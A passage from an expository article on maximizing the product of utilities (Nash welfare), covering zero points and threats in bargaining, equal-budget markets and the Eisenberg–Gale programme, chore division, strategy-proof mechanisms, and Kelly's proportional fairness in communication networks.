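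Where to set zero utility is therefore an ethical choice. If zero is the least a person needs to live decently, the product gives very high priority to anyone just above that level. If zero is Kaneko and Nakamura's worst state, ordinary policies change most people's utilities by small percentages, so the product behaves like a sum of people's gains, each divided by that person's distance from the worst state.

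A related objection is that if one person has a utility of 0, the product is 0 whatever everyone else has. If a million people have a utility of 100 and one has 0, the product is lower than if all of them had a utility of 1. It stays at 0 if the million rise to 200, so the ranking ignores a large improvement that harms nobody. Avoiding this is hard without giving up either impartiality or independence from the units used for each person's utility. An impartial ranking ties (1, 0) with (0, 1), and if units don't matter, doubling the first person's utilities means that (2, 0) also ties with (0, 1). So (2, 0) ties with (1, 0), even though the first person is better off in (2, 0). Kaneko and Nakamura avoid the problem by putting the zero below every outcome under consideration. Someone who accepts that zero can reply that a utility close to it describes a catastrophe, which should rank very low,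 but someone who sets the zero at the status quo can't give this reply.

### Threats and unequal power

If the zero point for each person's utility is a disagreement point, it can reflect bargaining power. Bill's share of the 18 dollars rose from 9 to 11 when he threatened to break some of Jack's things. A theory of bargaining should predict this, but it is hard to see why a society should consider the result fairer.

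The philosopher John Rawls made this objection to Richard Braithwaite, who had used a related bargaining method to advise two neighbours, Matthew and Luke. Matthew plays the trumpet, Luke plays the piano, and each spoils the other's music if they play on the same evening. Matthew would rather both played than neither, but Luke would rather have silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) adds that if Matthew were a drummer who did not care whether Luke played, the same analysis would let him play whenever he liked. Rawls writes, "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness." He proposes instead that people agree on general principles before they know the cases in which those principles will help or hurt them.

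In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) quotes a later passage in which Rawls extends the point beyond threats to include wealth, political power and native endowments. On this view, using the status quo as the zero point is also suspect, because past advantages helped produce it.

Someone who sees morality as an arrangement for mutual advantage can reply that the stronger party will not keep to terms that ignore its strength. This may explain why people comply with an agreement, but it does not show that the agreement is just. A better reply is that the gains in the product need not be measured from a point set by threats. Kaneko and Nakamura measure them from a worst state, which Matthew's threats cannot change. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* keeps the disagreement point but sets it by a moral rule, so that it represents people's rights and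 equalises their bargaining power. In both cases someone must first judge separately where people should start, and the product divides fairly only what is left.

### Need and intensity

Independence of units also leaves out information that many people consider important. Suppose two patients share twelve doses of a painkiller. Each dose relieves a mild ache in one patient and agony in the other. If each patient's utility is zero without treatment and rises in proportion to the doses received, the product is highest when each gets six doses, however much worse the agony is than the ache.

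The choice of zero can make the product sensitive to need. Suppose each patient's utility is measured in their own units from a common worst state. The patient with the mild ache has a utility of 80 plus 1 per dose, and the patient in agony has 10 plus 5 per dose. If the first patient gets x doses, the product is (80 + x)(70 − 5x), which is highest when x is 0, so all twelve doses go to the patient in agony. The units are still not comparable, but a dose now raises the second patient's utility by a much larger percentage. The product therefore takes account of how badly off people are only if the zero is the same kind of state for everyone, not whatever each person has now.

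The product ignores how intense people's preferences are, which is an advantage when nobody can check their intensity. In the shared fitness room, a listener can claim to enjoy jazz ten times as much as others enjoy rock. Moulin shows that this exaggeration can change the result under the sum, and that understating enjoyment benefits the listener under the egalitarian rule. Neither affects the result under the product. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) uses the same property to measure how much a system loses when its users act selfishly. Rescaling one player's utility changes the measured loss when welfare is a sum, but not when it is a product.

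The argument from tastes loses its force when everyone can see what is at stake. Moulin imagines five sinking boats and a rescuer who can reach only one. The rescuer would maximize the product of people's chances of survival by drawing lots, with each boat's chance proportional to the number of people aboard. Moulin thinks nobody would hesitate to go to the boat with the most people, which would maximize the sum of those chances. If the five radio stations instead carried news from the listeners' five home towns, Moulin would find equal time more sensible, because the broadcasts would then meet a need that all the listeners share.

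## Dividing divisible goods with equal budgets and prices

The product of utilities depends on which outcome counts as zero for each person. When people divide goods that none of them owns yet, such as an inheritance or time on a shared computer, the natural zero is receiving nothing. With that zero, and for a wide class of tastes, the division that maximizes the product is the same as the one reached in a market where everyone spends an equal budget of play money at prices that leave nothing unsold.

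### Envy and equal budgets

Splitting every good equally treats everyone alike, but it is wasteful when tastes differ, because people could then gain by trading. In 1967 the economist Duncan Foley proposed a test that allows people to receive different bundles, as long as nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. According to Thomson's *Fair Allocation Rules* (2007), the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen had already described this test in 1953. Economists call a division that passes it envy-free. Each person judges the bundles only by their own tastes, so the test doesn't require comparing utilities between people.

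The equal split is envy-free, so the difficulty is avoiding both envy and waste. *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (Varian, 1974) introduced a method that does this, called competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (CEEI). Each of n people gets a budget of 1, which is worthless except for buying the goods. Prices are set so that when everyone buys the best bundle they can afford, the purchases add up to exactly what is available.

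It is envy-free because everyone has the same budget. Anyone who preferred another person's bundle could have bought it.

The division is also Pareto optimal. Suppose another division made one person better off and nobody worse off. That person's new bundle must cost more than 1, or they would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least 1, because with money left over they could have bought something better. The new bundles would then cost more than n in total, which is impossible because all the goods together cost exactly n, since n people spent their whole budgets on them.

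Finally, everyone gets a bundle worth at least 1/n of their value for all the goods together. A 1/n share of every good costs exactly 1, so everyone can afford it and buys something else only if they value it at least as much. With additive utilities, this share is worth 1/n of their value for all the goods.

Such prices exist under standard assumptions. The main one is that preferences are convex, which means that people like a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as much as either one. Thomson reports that Varian found cases without convexity where every Pareto optimal division causes envy.

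Czechoslovakia used something close to an equal-budget market to privatise state firms in the early 1990s. Each citizen could buy 1,000 vouchers for about 35 dollars and use them to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, report that over 90 percent of those eligible took part. In philosophy, Ronald Dworkin's 1981 theory of equality of resources relied heavily on envy-free division, according to an *Editors' Note* to a later essay by Varian.

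Equal budgets make sense if everyone has an equal claim to the goods, but they don't settle what people deserve for producing them. Thomson notes that once people differ in productivity, there may be no division of work and output that is both envy-free and Pareto optimal. Equal budgets also leave out differences in need, and so does maximizing the product, which gave the two patients equal doses of a painkiller.

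### Chocolate and vanilla

Suppose Alice and George divide a cake that is part chocolate and part vanilla. Alice values all the chocolate at 9 and all the vanilla at 1, while George values them at 6 and 4. Each person's utility from a flavor is proportional to the amount they get, and their total utility is the sum over the two flavors.

Alice cares relatively more about chocolate, so an efficient division gives her chocolate before any vanilla. If she gets a fraction x of the chocolate and George gets everything else, the product is

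9x · (10 − 6x)

which is largest at x = 5/6. Alice's utility is then 7.5 and George's is 5.

The market leads to the same division. George buys both flavours, so both must give him the same value per unit of money, and their prices must be in the ratio 6 to 4. The two budgets add up to 2, so the chocolate costs 1.2 and the vanilla 0.8. Alice spends her whole budget on 1/1.2, or 5/6, of the chocolate. George pays 0.8 for the vanilla and spends the remaining 0.2 on the last sixth of the chocolate.

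| Division | Alice's part | Alice's utility | George's utility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | Half of each flavour | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2/3 of the chocolate | 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| Largest product, or equal budgets | 5/6 of the chocolate | 7.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Largest sum | All the chocolate | 9 | 4 | 13 | 36 |

Maximizing the sum leaves George with 4, less than half of the 10 at which he values the whole cake. He envies Alice, whose chocolate he values at 6. The division also depends on the scale of the numbers. If George's were 12 and 8, which describe the same tastes, maximizing the sum would give him the whole cake. The division that maximizes the product and the market division would not change.

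George may still feel that he does badly out of the market, since he gets 5, the same as from an equal split, and Alice receives the entire gain from their different tastes. The efficient divisions that cause no envy give Alice between 5/9 and 5/6 of the chocolate, and the market gives her 5/6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky division, with 6 each, is also envy-free here and shares the gain. George gains nothing in the market because he buys both flavours, so prices match his valuations and every bundle he can afford is worth at most 5 to him. With many buyers, one person's tastes usually have less influence on prices.

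### The Eisenberg–Gale programme

The agreement between the market and the product is a theorem. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale published the underlying result in a 1959 paper on pari-mutuel betting, where the money staked on each horse determines the odds. In the corresponding market, named after the economist Irving Fisher, buyers with fixed budgets compete for a fixed supply of goods.

Let bᵢ be person i's budget, vᵢⱼ the value to that person of all of good j, and xᵢⱼ the fraction of good j that the person gets. With additive utilities, uᵢ is the sum of vᵢⱼxᵢⱼ over all the goods. The Eisenberg–Gale programme is to maximise

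b₁ log u₁ + b₂ log u₂ + ⋯ + bₙ log uₙ

subject to the conditions that no share is negative and that the shares of each good add up to at most 1. When the budgets are equal, this amounts to maximising the product of utilities.

Nothing in the programme mentions prices. They come from the method of Lagrange multipliers, which attaches a number pⱼ to the limited supply of each good j. This number measures how fast the maximum would rise if there were more of the good. Giving person i slightly more of good j raises the objective at the rate bᵢvᵢⱼ/uᵢ. At the optimum,

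bᵢvᵢⱼ/uᵢ ≤ pⱼ, with equality if person i gets some of good j

At the optimum, everyone who gets some of a good has the same ratio of value for that good to total utility, and no one else has a higher ratio. Otherwise, moving a little of the good from one person to another would raise the objective. For the chocolate, the ratio is 9/7.5 for Alice and 6/5 for George, both equal to 1.2. For the vanilla, it is 4/5, or 0.8, for George and 0.13 for Alice, who gets none. The multipliers, 1.2 for chocolate and 0.8 for vanilla, are the market prices.

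Irfan, in *Solving Fisher’s Market*, derives the rest of the market from these conditions:

1. Everyone spends exactly their budget. For each good that person i gets, the condition is an equality. Multiply it by xᵢⱼ and add over the goods. The right side becomes the cost of the bundle, and the left side becomes bᵢuᵢ/uᵢ, which is bᵢ.

2. Nobody can afford anything better. Rearranging the condition gives vᵢⱼ/pⱼ ≤ uᵢ/bᵢ, so no good gives person i more than uᵢ/bᵢ of utility per unit of money. A budget of bᵢ therefore buys at most uᵢ, which is what the person already has.

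3. Nothing that anyone wants remains unsold. If somebody values good j, the condition makes its price positive, and the optimum never leaves over any of a good with a positive price.

Conversely, the purchases in any market equilibrium satisfy the same conditions, and because the objective is concave, any division that satisfies them maximizes the product. The equilibrium divisions are therefore exactly the divisions with the largest product. Each person gets the same utility in all of these divisions, though the bundles can differ, for example when two people with identical tastes swap bundles. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (2025) uses the equivalence between equilibrium and the largest product to study people who lie about their tastes.

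Budgets act as bargaining weights. The division with the largest sum of utilities gives Alice all the chocolate and George all the vanilla. It is a market equilibrium only if Alice's budget is between 1.5 and 9 times George's, so anyone who defends it as fair has to explain why she should have at least 1.5 times as much to spend.

The equivalence justifies maximizing the product without appealing to bargaining. A person with no view on Nash's axioms will reach the same division if they think people with equal claims should have equal purchasing power. The equivalence also makes the market easier to use, since one can compute the outcome by maximizing the product instead of waiting for buyers and sellers to find the right prices.

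Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017) report in *Competitive division of a mixed manna* that, with additive utilities, increasing the supply of something everyone likes leaves nobody worse off under the competitive rule. In general, Nash's rule can make a person worse off when the feasible set grows, which was Kalai and Smorodinsky's main objection to it. If the amount of vanilla doubles in our example, George gets all of it and his utility rises from 5 to 8. He stops buying chocolate, so Alice gets all the chocolate and her utility rises from 7.5 to 9, although she eats no vanilla.

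The division also stays the same when someone lowers a losing bid. Alice gets no vanilla, so lowering her value for it from 1 to 0 changes nothing. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that, for additive utilities, the competitive rule is characterised by this property together with the requirement that the division never leave some people better off than with nothing and others worse off.

### When utility does not scale with the bundle

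Eisenberg extended the theorem in 1961 to concave utilities that are homogeneous of degree one, so doubling a bundle doubles its utility. These include the utilities of people who want goods in fixed proportions, such as processors and memory for a computing job. They exclude utilities that rise more and more slowly as the whole bundle grows.

In the earlier example, where two people divide 100 dollars and the second person's utility is the square root of the amount received, a market with equal budgets doesn't maximize the product of utilities. The market gives each person 50 dollars, because there is only one good and both want as much of it as possible. Maximizing the product of their utilities gives them 66.7 and 33.3 dollars. With the multiplier for that division as the price, the second person spends only half of the budget.

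The cause lies in the step where the budgets come out exactly spent. With general utilities, the slope of person i's utility for good j takes the place of vᵢⱼ, and the person's spending becomes

bᵢ · (sum over goods of xᵢⱼ × slope) / uᵢ

If utility scales with the bundle, the sum in brackets equals uᵢ and the whole budget is spent. If utility flattens out, the sum can be smaller than uᵢ, and some money is left over. For the square root, the sum is exactly half of uᵢ, so maximizing the product gives the second person the share of a buyer with half a budget. The market outcome depends only on what people would choose, while the product also depends on how fast their utility flattens. Anyone who thinks people should not get a smaller share for being risk-averse has reason to prefer the market here.

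Garg, Tao and Végh (2024) show in *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* that when utilities are concave but don't scale, the division with the largest product gives everyone at least half the utility of the best bundle they could afford at the multiplier prices. At those prices, person i's last unit of money buys uᵢ/bᵢ of utility, and further units buy no more than that, so even a person with a full budget left over could at most double their utility. With equal budgets, nobody therefore values another person's bundle at more than twice their own. In the 100-dollar example, the second person would get a utility of 8.16 from the first person's money, compared with 5.77 from their own.

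Garg and colleagues also prove that the geometric mean of utilities in any market equilibrium is at least 69 percent of the highest possible. No higher percentage holds in general.

This average can hide large differences for individuals, because without homogeneity a market can have several equilibria. One of the paper's examples has ten people and ten goods. Nine of the people each value a different one of the first nine goods, up to one unit, and also get a tiny benefit from the tenth good. The tenth person wants only the tenth good. In one equilibrium, every good costs 1, each person buys the good they value most, and the tenth person has a utility of 1. In another, the first nine goods are free and the tenth costs 10. The nine take the goods they value most and spend their whole budgets on the tenth good, which leaves the tenth person with a tenth of it.

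Maximizing the product selects the first of these equilibria. For a broad class of utilities, including those where each good contributes separately with diminishing returns, Garg and colleagues prove that maximizing the product gives everyone at least half of what they would get in their favourite equilibrium. No similar guarantee holds in the other direction, because a person can do many times better when the product is maximized than in the only market equilibrium.

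Maximising the product remains a convex problem for any concave utilities, so standard methods solve it quickly. But finding market prices is PPAD-hard even when each good's value to a person rises along a few straight segments, so there is probably no fast method. Maximising the product is therefore the practical choice when an authority needs a predictable answer and can accept some envy.

The competitive rule also no longer maximises the product of utilities when there are limits on what one person may receive. Bogomolnaia and colleagues give the example of dividing chances of getting indivisible objects when nobody can use more than one. Economists still recommend a version of the competitive rule for this problem.

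### Chores and mixtures of good and bad

People also divide things they would rather not have, such as housework, teaching loads or a partnership's debts. Each chore then has a wage instead of a price, and everyone must earn the same amount instead of spending the same budget. Each person picks the least unpleasant way to earn that amount. The resulting division is still envy-free and Pareto optimal, but there can be more than one.

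Bogomolnaia and colleagues illustrate this with two people and three items. Suppose the people are Ana and Ben, who share the cooking, cleaning and shopping. Doing all the cooking gives Ana 1 unit of disutility, all the cleaning 3 and all the shopping 1. For Ben the numbers are 2, 1 and 1, and the example has four equilibria.

| Ana's chores (Ben does the rest) | Wages for cooking, cleaning, shopping | Ana's disutility | Ben's disutility | Product |
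|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooking, half the shopping | 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Cooking, shopping | 1, 2, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cooking, shopping, a sixth of the cleaning | 1, 3, 1 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 2.08 |

In each row Ana and Ben earn the same, and neither would swap chores with the other. But Ana's burden in the last row is two and a half times her burden in the first.

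Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that the equilibria are the critical points of the product of disutilities among the Pareto optimal divisions where everyone has some disutility. These include local maxima, such as the second and fourth rows, and local minima, such as the third. None of them has the smallest possible product, which is zero and results when one person does everything. Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest choosing the equilibrium with the largest product, here the even outcome of 1.5 each. The number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of people or chores, whichever is smaller.

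When a division includes both good and bad items, the theorem has three cases. Suppose that Ana and Ben have a gift to divide along with the cooking and cleaning, instead of the shopping, and that they value it equally. If the gift is worth 3, Ana can cook, Ben can clean, and each can take half the gift, for a utility of 0.5 each. Since both can gain, the equilibrium is unique and maximises the product of utilities, as with ordinary goods. If the gift is worth 2, the best they can both do is break even, which is the equilibrium. If it is worth 1, they can't both avoid a loss, and the equilibrium is a critical point of the product of disutilities.

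Dividing time off instead of chores does not avoid these difficulties. Time off is a good, but it differs from other goods because each person can use only a limited amount. If n people share one chore, there are n − 1 units of time off from it, and no person can use more than one.

Other rules for dividing chores have difficulties too. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that no rule can always pick a single Pareto optimal outcome, leave everyone at least as well off as if they did 1/n of every chore, and ensure that nobody becomes worse off when there is less work to do. With three or more people, any rule that picks a single envy-free and Pareto optimal outcome must sometimes switch to a very different one after a tiny change in preferences.

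Computing an equilibrium is also harder for chores. A method that repeatedly lowers the product of disutilities tends towards giving one person no work, because the product falls fastest when the smallest disutility shrinks. Boodaghians, Ray Chaudhury and Mehta (2021), in *Polynomial Time Algorithms to Find an Approximate Competitive Equilibrium for Chores*, avoid this by starting with disutilities too low to be feasible and raising their product until they reach the feasible set near an equilibrium. Their method can get as close to an equilibrium as desired in polynomial time.

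### Lying about tastes

So far the division has used people's true values, but whoever runs it usually has to ask for them, and George can gain by lying. Suppose he claims to value chocolate at just under 9 and vanilla at just over 1, which are nearly Alice's values. The prices move to about 1.8 for chocolate and 0.2 for vanilla. George still gets all the vanilla, because he claims to like it slightly more than Alice does, but he now pays only 0.2 for it. With the remaining 0.8 he buys 44 percent of the chocolate. His true utility rises from 5 to about 6.67, and Alice's falls from 7.5 to about 5.

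The lie works only if George knows Alice's tastes. If he goes too far and claims 9.5 for chocolate and 0.5 for vanilla, he seems to care more about chocolate than Alice does. He then gets 56 percent of the chocolate and no vanilla, for a true utility of 3.33, which is less than he would get by telling the truth.

Earlier research on Fisher markets had shown that with divisible goods, a lie can at most double the liar's utility, however many people there are. In *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation*, Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023) prove the same limit for resources that vary from place to place, such as land or a decorated cake. People have more ways to lie about such resources, because they can also misstate where the parts they like begin and end.

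Simina Brânzei, Vasilis Gkatzelis and Ruta Mehta studied what happens when everyone lies strategically about their preferences. They showed that in an equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their own report, the geometric mean of people's true utilities is still at least half of the maximum, although lying can make individuals much worse off.

A method is truthful if nobody ever gains by lying. Such methods exist, but Cole and colleagues note that none of them always produces the division with the largest product, even with two people and two goods. *Existence and Computation of Fair Allocations under Constraints* (2026) proves that a related conflict arises when constraints limit how divisible goods may be assigned. Truthfulness, fairness and efficiency then can't all hold together, though any two of them can.

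### Truthfulness by withholding goods

If the organiser could charge real money, payments could remove the reward for lying. Cole and colleagues achieve a similar effect without money by throwing away part of what each person would have received. Their partial allocation mechanism has three steps:

1. Find the division with the largest product of reported utilities.
2. For each person i, find the division that the others would have had if i were absent.
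3. Give person i the fraction fᵢ of every good in their bundle from step 1, where fᵢ is the product of the others' utilities with i present, divided by that product with i absent.

For Alice and George, step 1 gives utilities of 7.5 and 5. Without Alice, George would have the whole cake, worth 10 to him, so Alice keeps 5/10, or half, of her bundle. Without George, Alice would have a utility of 10, so George keeps 7.5/10, or three quarters, of his. Both end up with a utility of 3.75.

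To see why nobody gains by lying, write out what person i finally receives, for any bundle that i's report leads to:

(i's true utility from the bundle) × (product of the others' reported utilities) / (that product with i absent)

Person i's report does not affect the denominator. The numerator is the product of everyone's utilities, including i's true utility. When i reports truthfully, the first step maximizes this product, so no lie can make it larger. If George claims to share Alice's tastes, his bundle is worth 6.67 to him but Alice's utility falls to 5, so he keeps only half of the bundle and ends up with 3.33 instead of 3.75. The share of the bundle that each person gives up reflects the loss their presence causes the others.

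Everyone keeps at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the utility they would get in the division with the largest product. In any change from that division, the percentage gains add up to no more than the percentage losses. A person who is removed loses 100 percent, so the others' gains add up to at most 100 percent. The product of the others' utilities rises most when these gains are spread evenly, by a factor of (1 + 1/(n − 1))^(n − 1) for n people. This factor is 2 for two people and always stays below e, so the fraction that a person keeps is at least ½ for two people and always more than 1/e. Cole and colleagues also prove that the result is envy-free when utilities are additive.

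The waste is hard to accept in small problems, because an equal split of each flavour is also truthful and envy-free, and it gives Alice and George 5 each instead of 3.75. If two people divide a single good they like equally, the mechanism gives each a quarter of it and throws away half. It does much better when tastes differ. If ten people each want a different good, each gets all of the good they want, because nobody's presence hurts anyone else. An equal split would give each person only a tenth of that good.

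No other truthful method can do much better in the worst case. Cole and colleagues prove that with n people, no such method can guarantee everyone more than (n + 1)/(2n) of the utility they would get from the allocation that maximizes the product of utilities. This bound is three quarters for two people and approaches one half as n grows. The proof uses people who each care mostly about one item but could pretend to value all items equally.

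An organiser who can tolerate some lying can waste less. Bei and colleagues describe a family of mechanisms that fall between the plain product rule and the partial allocation mechanism, depending on a parameter c from 0 to 1. Lying can multiply a person's utility by at most 2^(1 − c), and everyone gets at least a fraction e^(−c) of the utility they would get from the allocation with the largest product. At c = ½, lying can raise a person's utility by at most about 41 percent, and everyone gets at least about 61 percent of their utility under the largest product.

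The loss is also small when many people compete for each item. Cole and colleagues designed a second mechanism for cases like the Czechoslovak voucher sale, with additive utilities and far more bidders than firms. If the equilibrium price of every item is at least ten times one person's budget, that mechanism is truthful and gives everyone at least 10/11 (about 91 percent) of the utility they would get from the allocation with the largest product of utilities.

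## Proportional fairness in communication networks

The links of a data network have limited capacity, and a file that crosses several links uses the same amount of capacity on each. Engineers call file transfers elastic traffic because they can run at whatever rate the network allows. In 1997 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Kelly asked how elastic flows should share the links. He proposed a condition on percentage changes in the rates that selects the allocation with the largest product of rates.

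In the model, each flow has a fixed route, and an allocation assigns each flow a rate. An allocation is feasible if no rate is negative and the total rate on each link does not exceed its capacity. The feasible allocations form a convex set, because any weighted average of two feasible allocations is also feasible.

### The condition on percentage changes

Kelly's term for the allocation is proportionally fair. A feasible allocation x, with all rates positive, has this property if every other feasible allocation x′ satisfies

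(x′₁ − x₁)/x₁ + (x′₂ − x₂)/x₂ + ⋯ + (x′ₙ − xₙ)/xₙ ≤ 0

Each term is the proportional change in one flow's rate, so the total percentage gains from any feasible change cannot exceed the total percentage losses.

The allocation with the largest product meets this condition. The slope of log x is 1/x, so, as in bargaining, a small change raises the product whenever the percentage gains add up to more than the percentage losses. If some x′ broke the condition, a small enough step towards it would raise the product above its maximum, which is impossible.

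The converse holds because the logarithm's curve lies on or below each of its tangents, so log x′ᵢ − log xᵢ ≤ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)/xᵢ for changes of any size. Summing over all flows shows that if x meets Kelly's condition, no other feasible allocation has a higher sum of logarithms.

Nothing in the argument is specific to data rates. Let n people have positive utilities u₁, …, uₙ at some point of a convex feasible set. That point has the highest Nash welfare exactly when every feasible u′ satisfies

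u′₁/u₁ + u′₂/u₂ + ⋯ + u′ₙ/uₙ ≤ n

Each ratio is the proportional change plus 1, so this is the same condition. It also appeared in the proof of Nash's theorem, where, after the best point was rescaled to (1, 1), no feasible point had coordinates summing to more than 2. If people have weights, each ratio is multiplied by that person's weight, and the right side becomes the sum of the weights.

When utilities can't be negative, no single ratio can exceed n, so everyone gets at least 1/n of the most they could get in any feasible outcome.

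### One long flow and two short ones

Massoulié (2007), in *Structural Properties of Proportional Fairness*, uses a network of two links, each with capacity 1. One long flow crosses both links, and each link carries a short flow of its own. If the long flow has rate x, each short flow can have rate 1 − x. The product of the three rates, x(1 − x)², is largest at x = 1/3.

| Rule | Long flow | Each short flow | Total | Product |
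|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.125 |
| Proportional fairness | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 | 0.148 |
| Largest total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Equal rates fail Kelly's test because moving from them to the rates in the second row lowers the long flow's rate by 33 percent and raises each short flow's rate by 33 percent, for a sum of +33 percent. The reverse move raises the long flow's rate by 50 percent and lowers each short flow's rate by 25 percent, for a sum of zero. Maximizing the total rate gives the long flow nothing, because each unit of its rate displaces one unit from each short flow.

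As in the market with equal budgets, the multipliers on the capacity limits act as prices. At the optimum, the slope of the logarithm at each flow's rate equals the total price of its route. Each short flow has a rate of 2/3 and uses one link, so each link's price is 1/(2/3), or 3/2. The long flow has a rate of 1/3, so the slope is 1/(1/3), or 3, which is the price of both links together. Each flow's spending, its rate times the price of its route, is therefore 1, with 1/3 × 3 for the long flow and 2/3 × 3/2 for each short flow.

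The long flow gets half as much as a short flow because it uses two links and a short flow uses one. With a row of four links and a short flow on each, the long flow would get 1/5 and each short flow 4/5. Someone who thinks that all users deserve the same rate, however far their data travels, will object. The reply is that equal rates give the long flow a larger share of the network, since it occupies capacity on every link it crosses. In the two-link network, equal rates are proportionally fair only if the long flow has twice the weight of each short flow.

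### Rate control without a central planner

Nobody on a large network knows every route and link. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, showed that users and links can find the optimum using only local information. They described two kinds of procedure, one in which users gradually adjust their rates and one in which links gradually adjust their prices.

In the first procedure, a link sends more congestion signals as its load grows, for example by marking a larger fraction of the packets that pass through. This fraction acts as the link's price. If λ is the sum of the prices along a flow's route, the flow's rate x changes over time according to

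dx/dt = κ(w − xλ)

where κ sets the speed of adjustment and w is the flow's weight. The rate rises steadily at a pace set by w and falls in proportion to the stream of congestion signals that the flow receives. It stops changing when xλ = w.

Suppose that all three flows in the example have a weight of 1 and start at 1/2, and that a full link has a price of 3/2. The long flow crosses two full links, so its signals arrive at a rate of 1/2 × 3, or 1.5, which is above 1, and it slows down. Each short flow's signals arrive at a rate of 1/2 × 3/2, or 0.75, so it speeds up. The long flow settles at 1/3 and the short flows at 2/3 each.

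The proof that they always settle uses a quantity that can only rise. Let V be the sum of the logarithms of the rates minus a cost for each link, where the cost grows with the link's load at a rate equal to its price. The slope of V with respect to one flow's rate is 1/x − λ, and with w = 1 that flow's rate changes at κx(1/x − λ). V therefore rises at a rate equal to the sum of

κx(1/x − λ)²

over all flows, which is positive until every flow has stopped changing. V has only one peak, so the rates end up there from any starting point. If the prices stay near zero until a link is almost full and then climb steeply, the peak lies close to the allocation with the largest product.

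In the second procedure, each user immediately sets x = w/λ, and each link raises its price when demand exceeds its capacity and lowers it when demand falls below capacity. If both links start with a price of 1, the long flow demands ½ and each short flow demands 1. Total demand at each link is then 1.5, so its price rises. At a price of 2, demand would be only 0.75, and at 3/2 it equals the capacity. Kelly (2003), in *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control*, compares this to tâtonnement in economics, in which prices adjust by trial and error towards the point where supply meets demand.

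Both procedures assume that congestion signals reach senders immediately. In practice the signals are delayed, and senders that react strongly to outdated signals can make the rates oscillate. Kelly explains that this limits how fast the adjustments can be.

### Weights that users pay for

The network can set all weights to 1, or it can let users choose their weights by paying for them, so that a user who pays w receives the rate w/λ. *Network Utility Maximization* (Chiang, 2005) presents Kelly's theorem that the resulting rates maximise the users' total utility if each user picks the payment that maximises their own utility minus the payment, and the network maximises the sum of w log x. The network's calculation does not require information about the users' utilities.

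Suppose every user in the two-link network values a rate of x at 2√x dollars. The long user then pays about 45 cents for a rate of 0.2, and the short users each pay about 89 cents for a rate of 0.8. The three rates are worth 4.47 dollars in total, compared with 4.42 dollars under equal weights.

With such payments, the product is only a way to reach the largest sum, and utility is measured in dollars, a common unit that Nash's theory does not need. The theorem also assumes that users ignore their own influence on prices. Whether the result is fair depends on why people pay different amounts. Someone with little money will choose a low weight even for an urgent transfer, so an operator who wants to treat users alike has reason to keep the weights equal.

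### What the Internet did instead

The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) governs the rate of most Internet transfers from the sender's side. In the classic version, which Kelly analysed in 2003, the sender speeds up slightly with each acknowledged packet and cuts its rate by half when a packet is lost. When losses are rare, this leads to a rate of about

(1/T)·√(2/p)

where T is the time a packet and its acknowledgement take for the round trip and p is the probability of loss. Proportional fairness would make the rate inversely proportional to p itself. The square root corresponds to a = 2 in the family of welfare functions that includes the sum and the product, so classic TCP leans further towards equal rates.

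In the two-link network with equal round-trip times, it would give the long flow about 0.41. But the factor 1/T lowers the rates of distant users. If the long flow's round trip takes twice as long as a short flow's, its rate falls to about 0.26, below the proportionally fair rate of one third.

Kelly points out that this bias can also distort how the network grows. Suppose a company can store copies of popular files either behind two short, congested links or behind one such link and a long, empty one. If the long link's round-trip time is more than about two and a half times a short link's, users get faster downloads from the nearer store, even though it uses twice as much scarce capacity. It has proved hard to remove the bias without making the rates unstable. Some variants of TCP come closer to maximising the product. Chiang lists TCP Vegas, which detects congestion from delays, as a protocol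 whose senders in effect maximise the sum of logarithms.

### Files that come and go

In a real network, users leave when their files have arrived, and new users take their place. Massoulié therefore asks whether the backlog of unfinished transfers grows without limit. Suppose that in the two-link network, new files for the long route bring in 0.3 units of data per second on average, and new files for each short route bring in 0.6. Each link then has to carry 0.9 units per second, which is less than its capacity. When every link's average load is below its capacity, the backlog doesn't grow without limit under either proportional fairness or the rule that favours the lowest rates.

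Massoulié shows that under a slightly modified version of proportional fairness, the long-run distribution of the number of transfers depends on the average file size but not on how sizes vary around it. A rough calculation suggests that the original and modified versions behave alike when there are many users. An operator can then plan capacity without knowing in detail what people download.

### Nash's solution and guaranteed rates

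Some engineers had used Nash's work before Kelly defined proportional fairness. Maximising total throughput can deny some users access, so Mazumdar, Mason and Douligeris (1991), in *Fairness in Network Optimal Flow Control*, looked for an efficient operating point that would still serve every user. They proposed defining fairness by Nash's axioms, which makes the network's objective a product of the users' individual objectives.

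One of their objectives is power, a user's throughput divided by the average delay. Earlier researchers had already suggested multiplying the users' powers, because maximising the power of the network as a whole seemed unfair. Suppose two users share a link of capacity 1, and the delay is 1 divided by the unused capacity, as in a standard queueing model. If each user selfishly maximises their own power, they reach a Nash equilibrium in which both send at 1/3 and each has a power of 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. Nash's bargaining theory leads instead to the largest product of powers, which they reach when both send at 1/4. This leaves half the link free and gives each user a higher power of 1/4 × 1/2, or 1/8.

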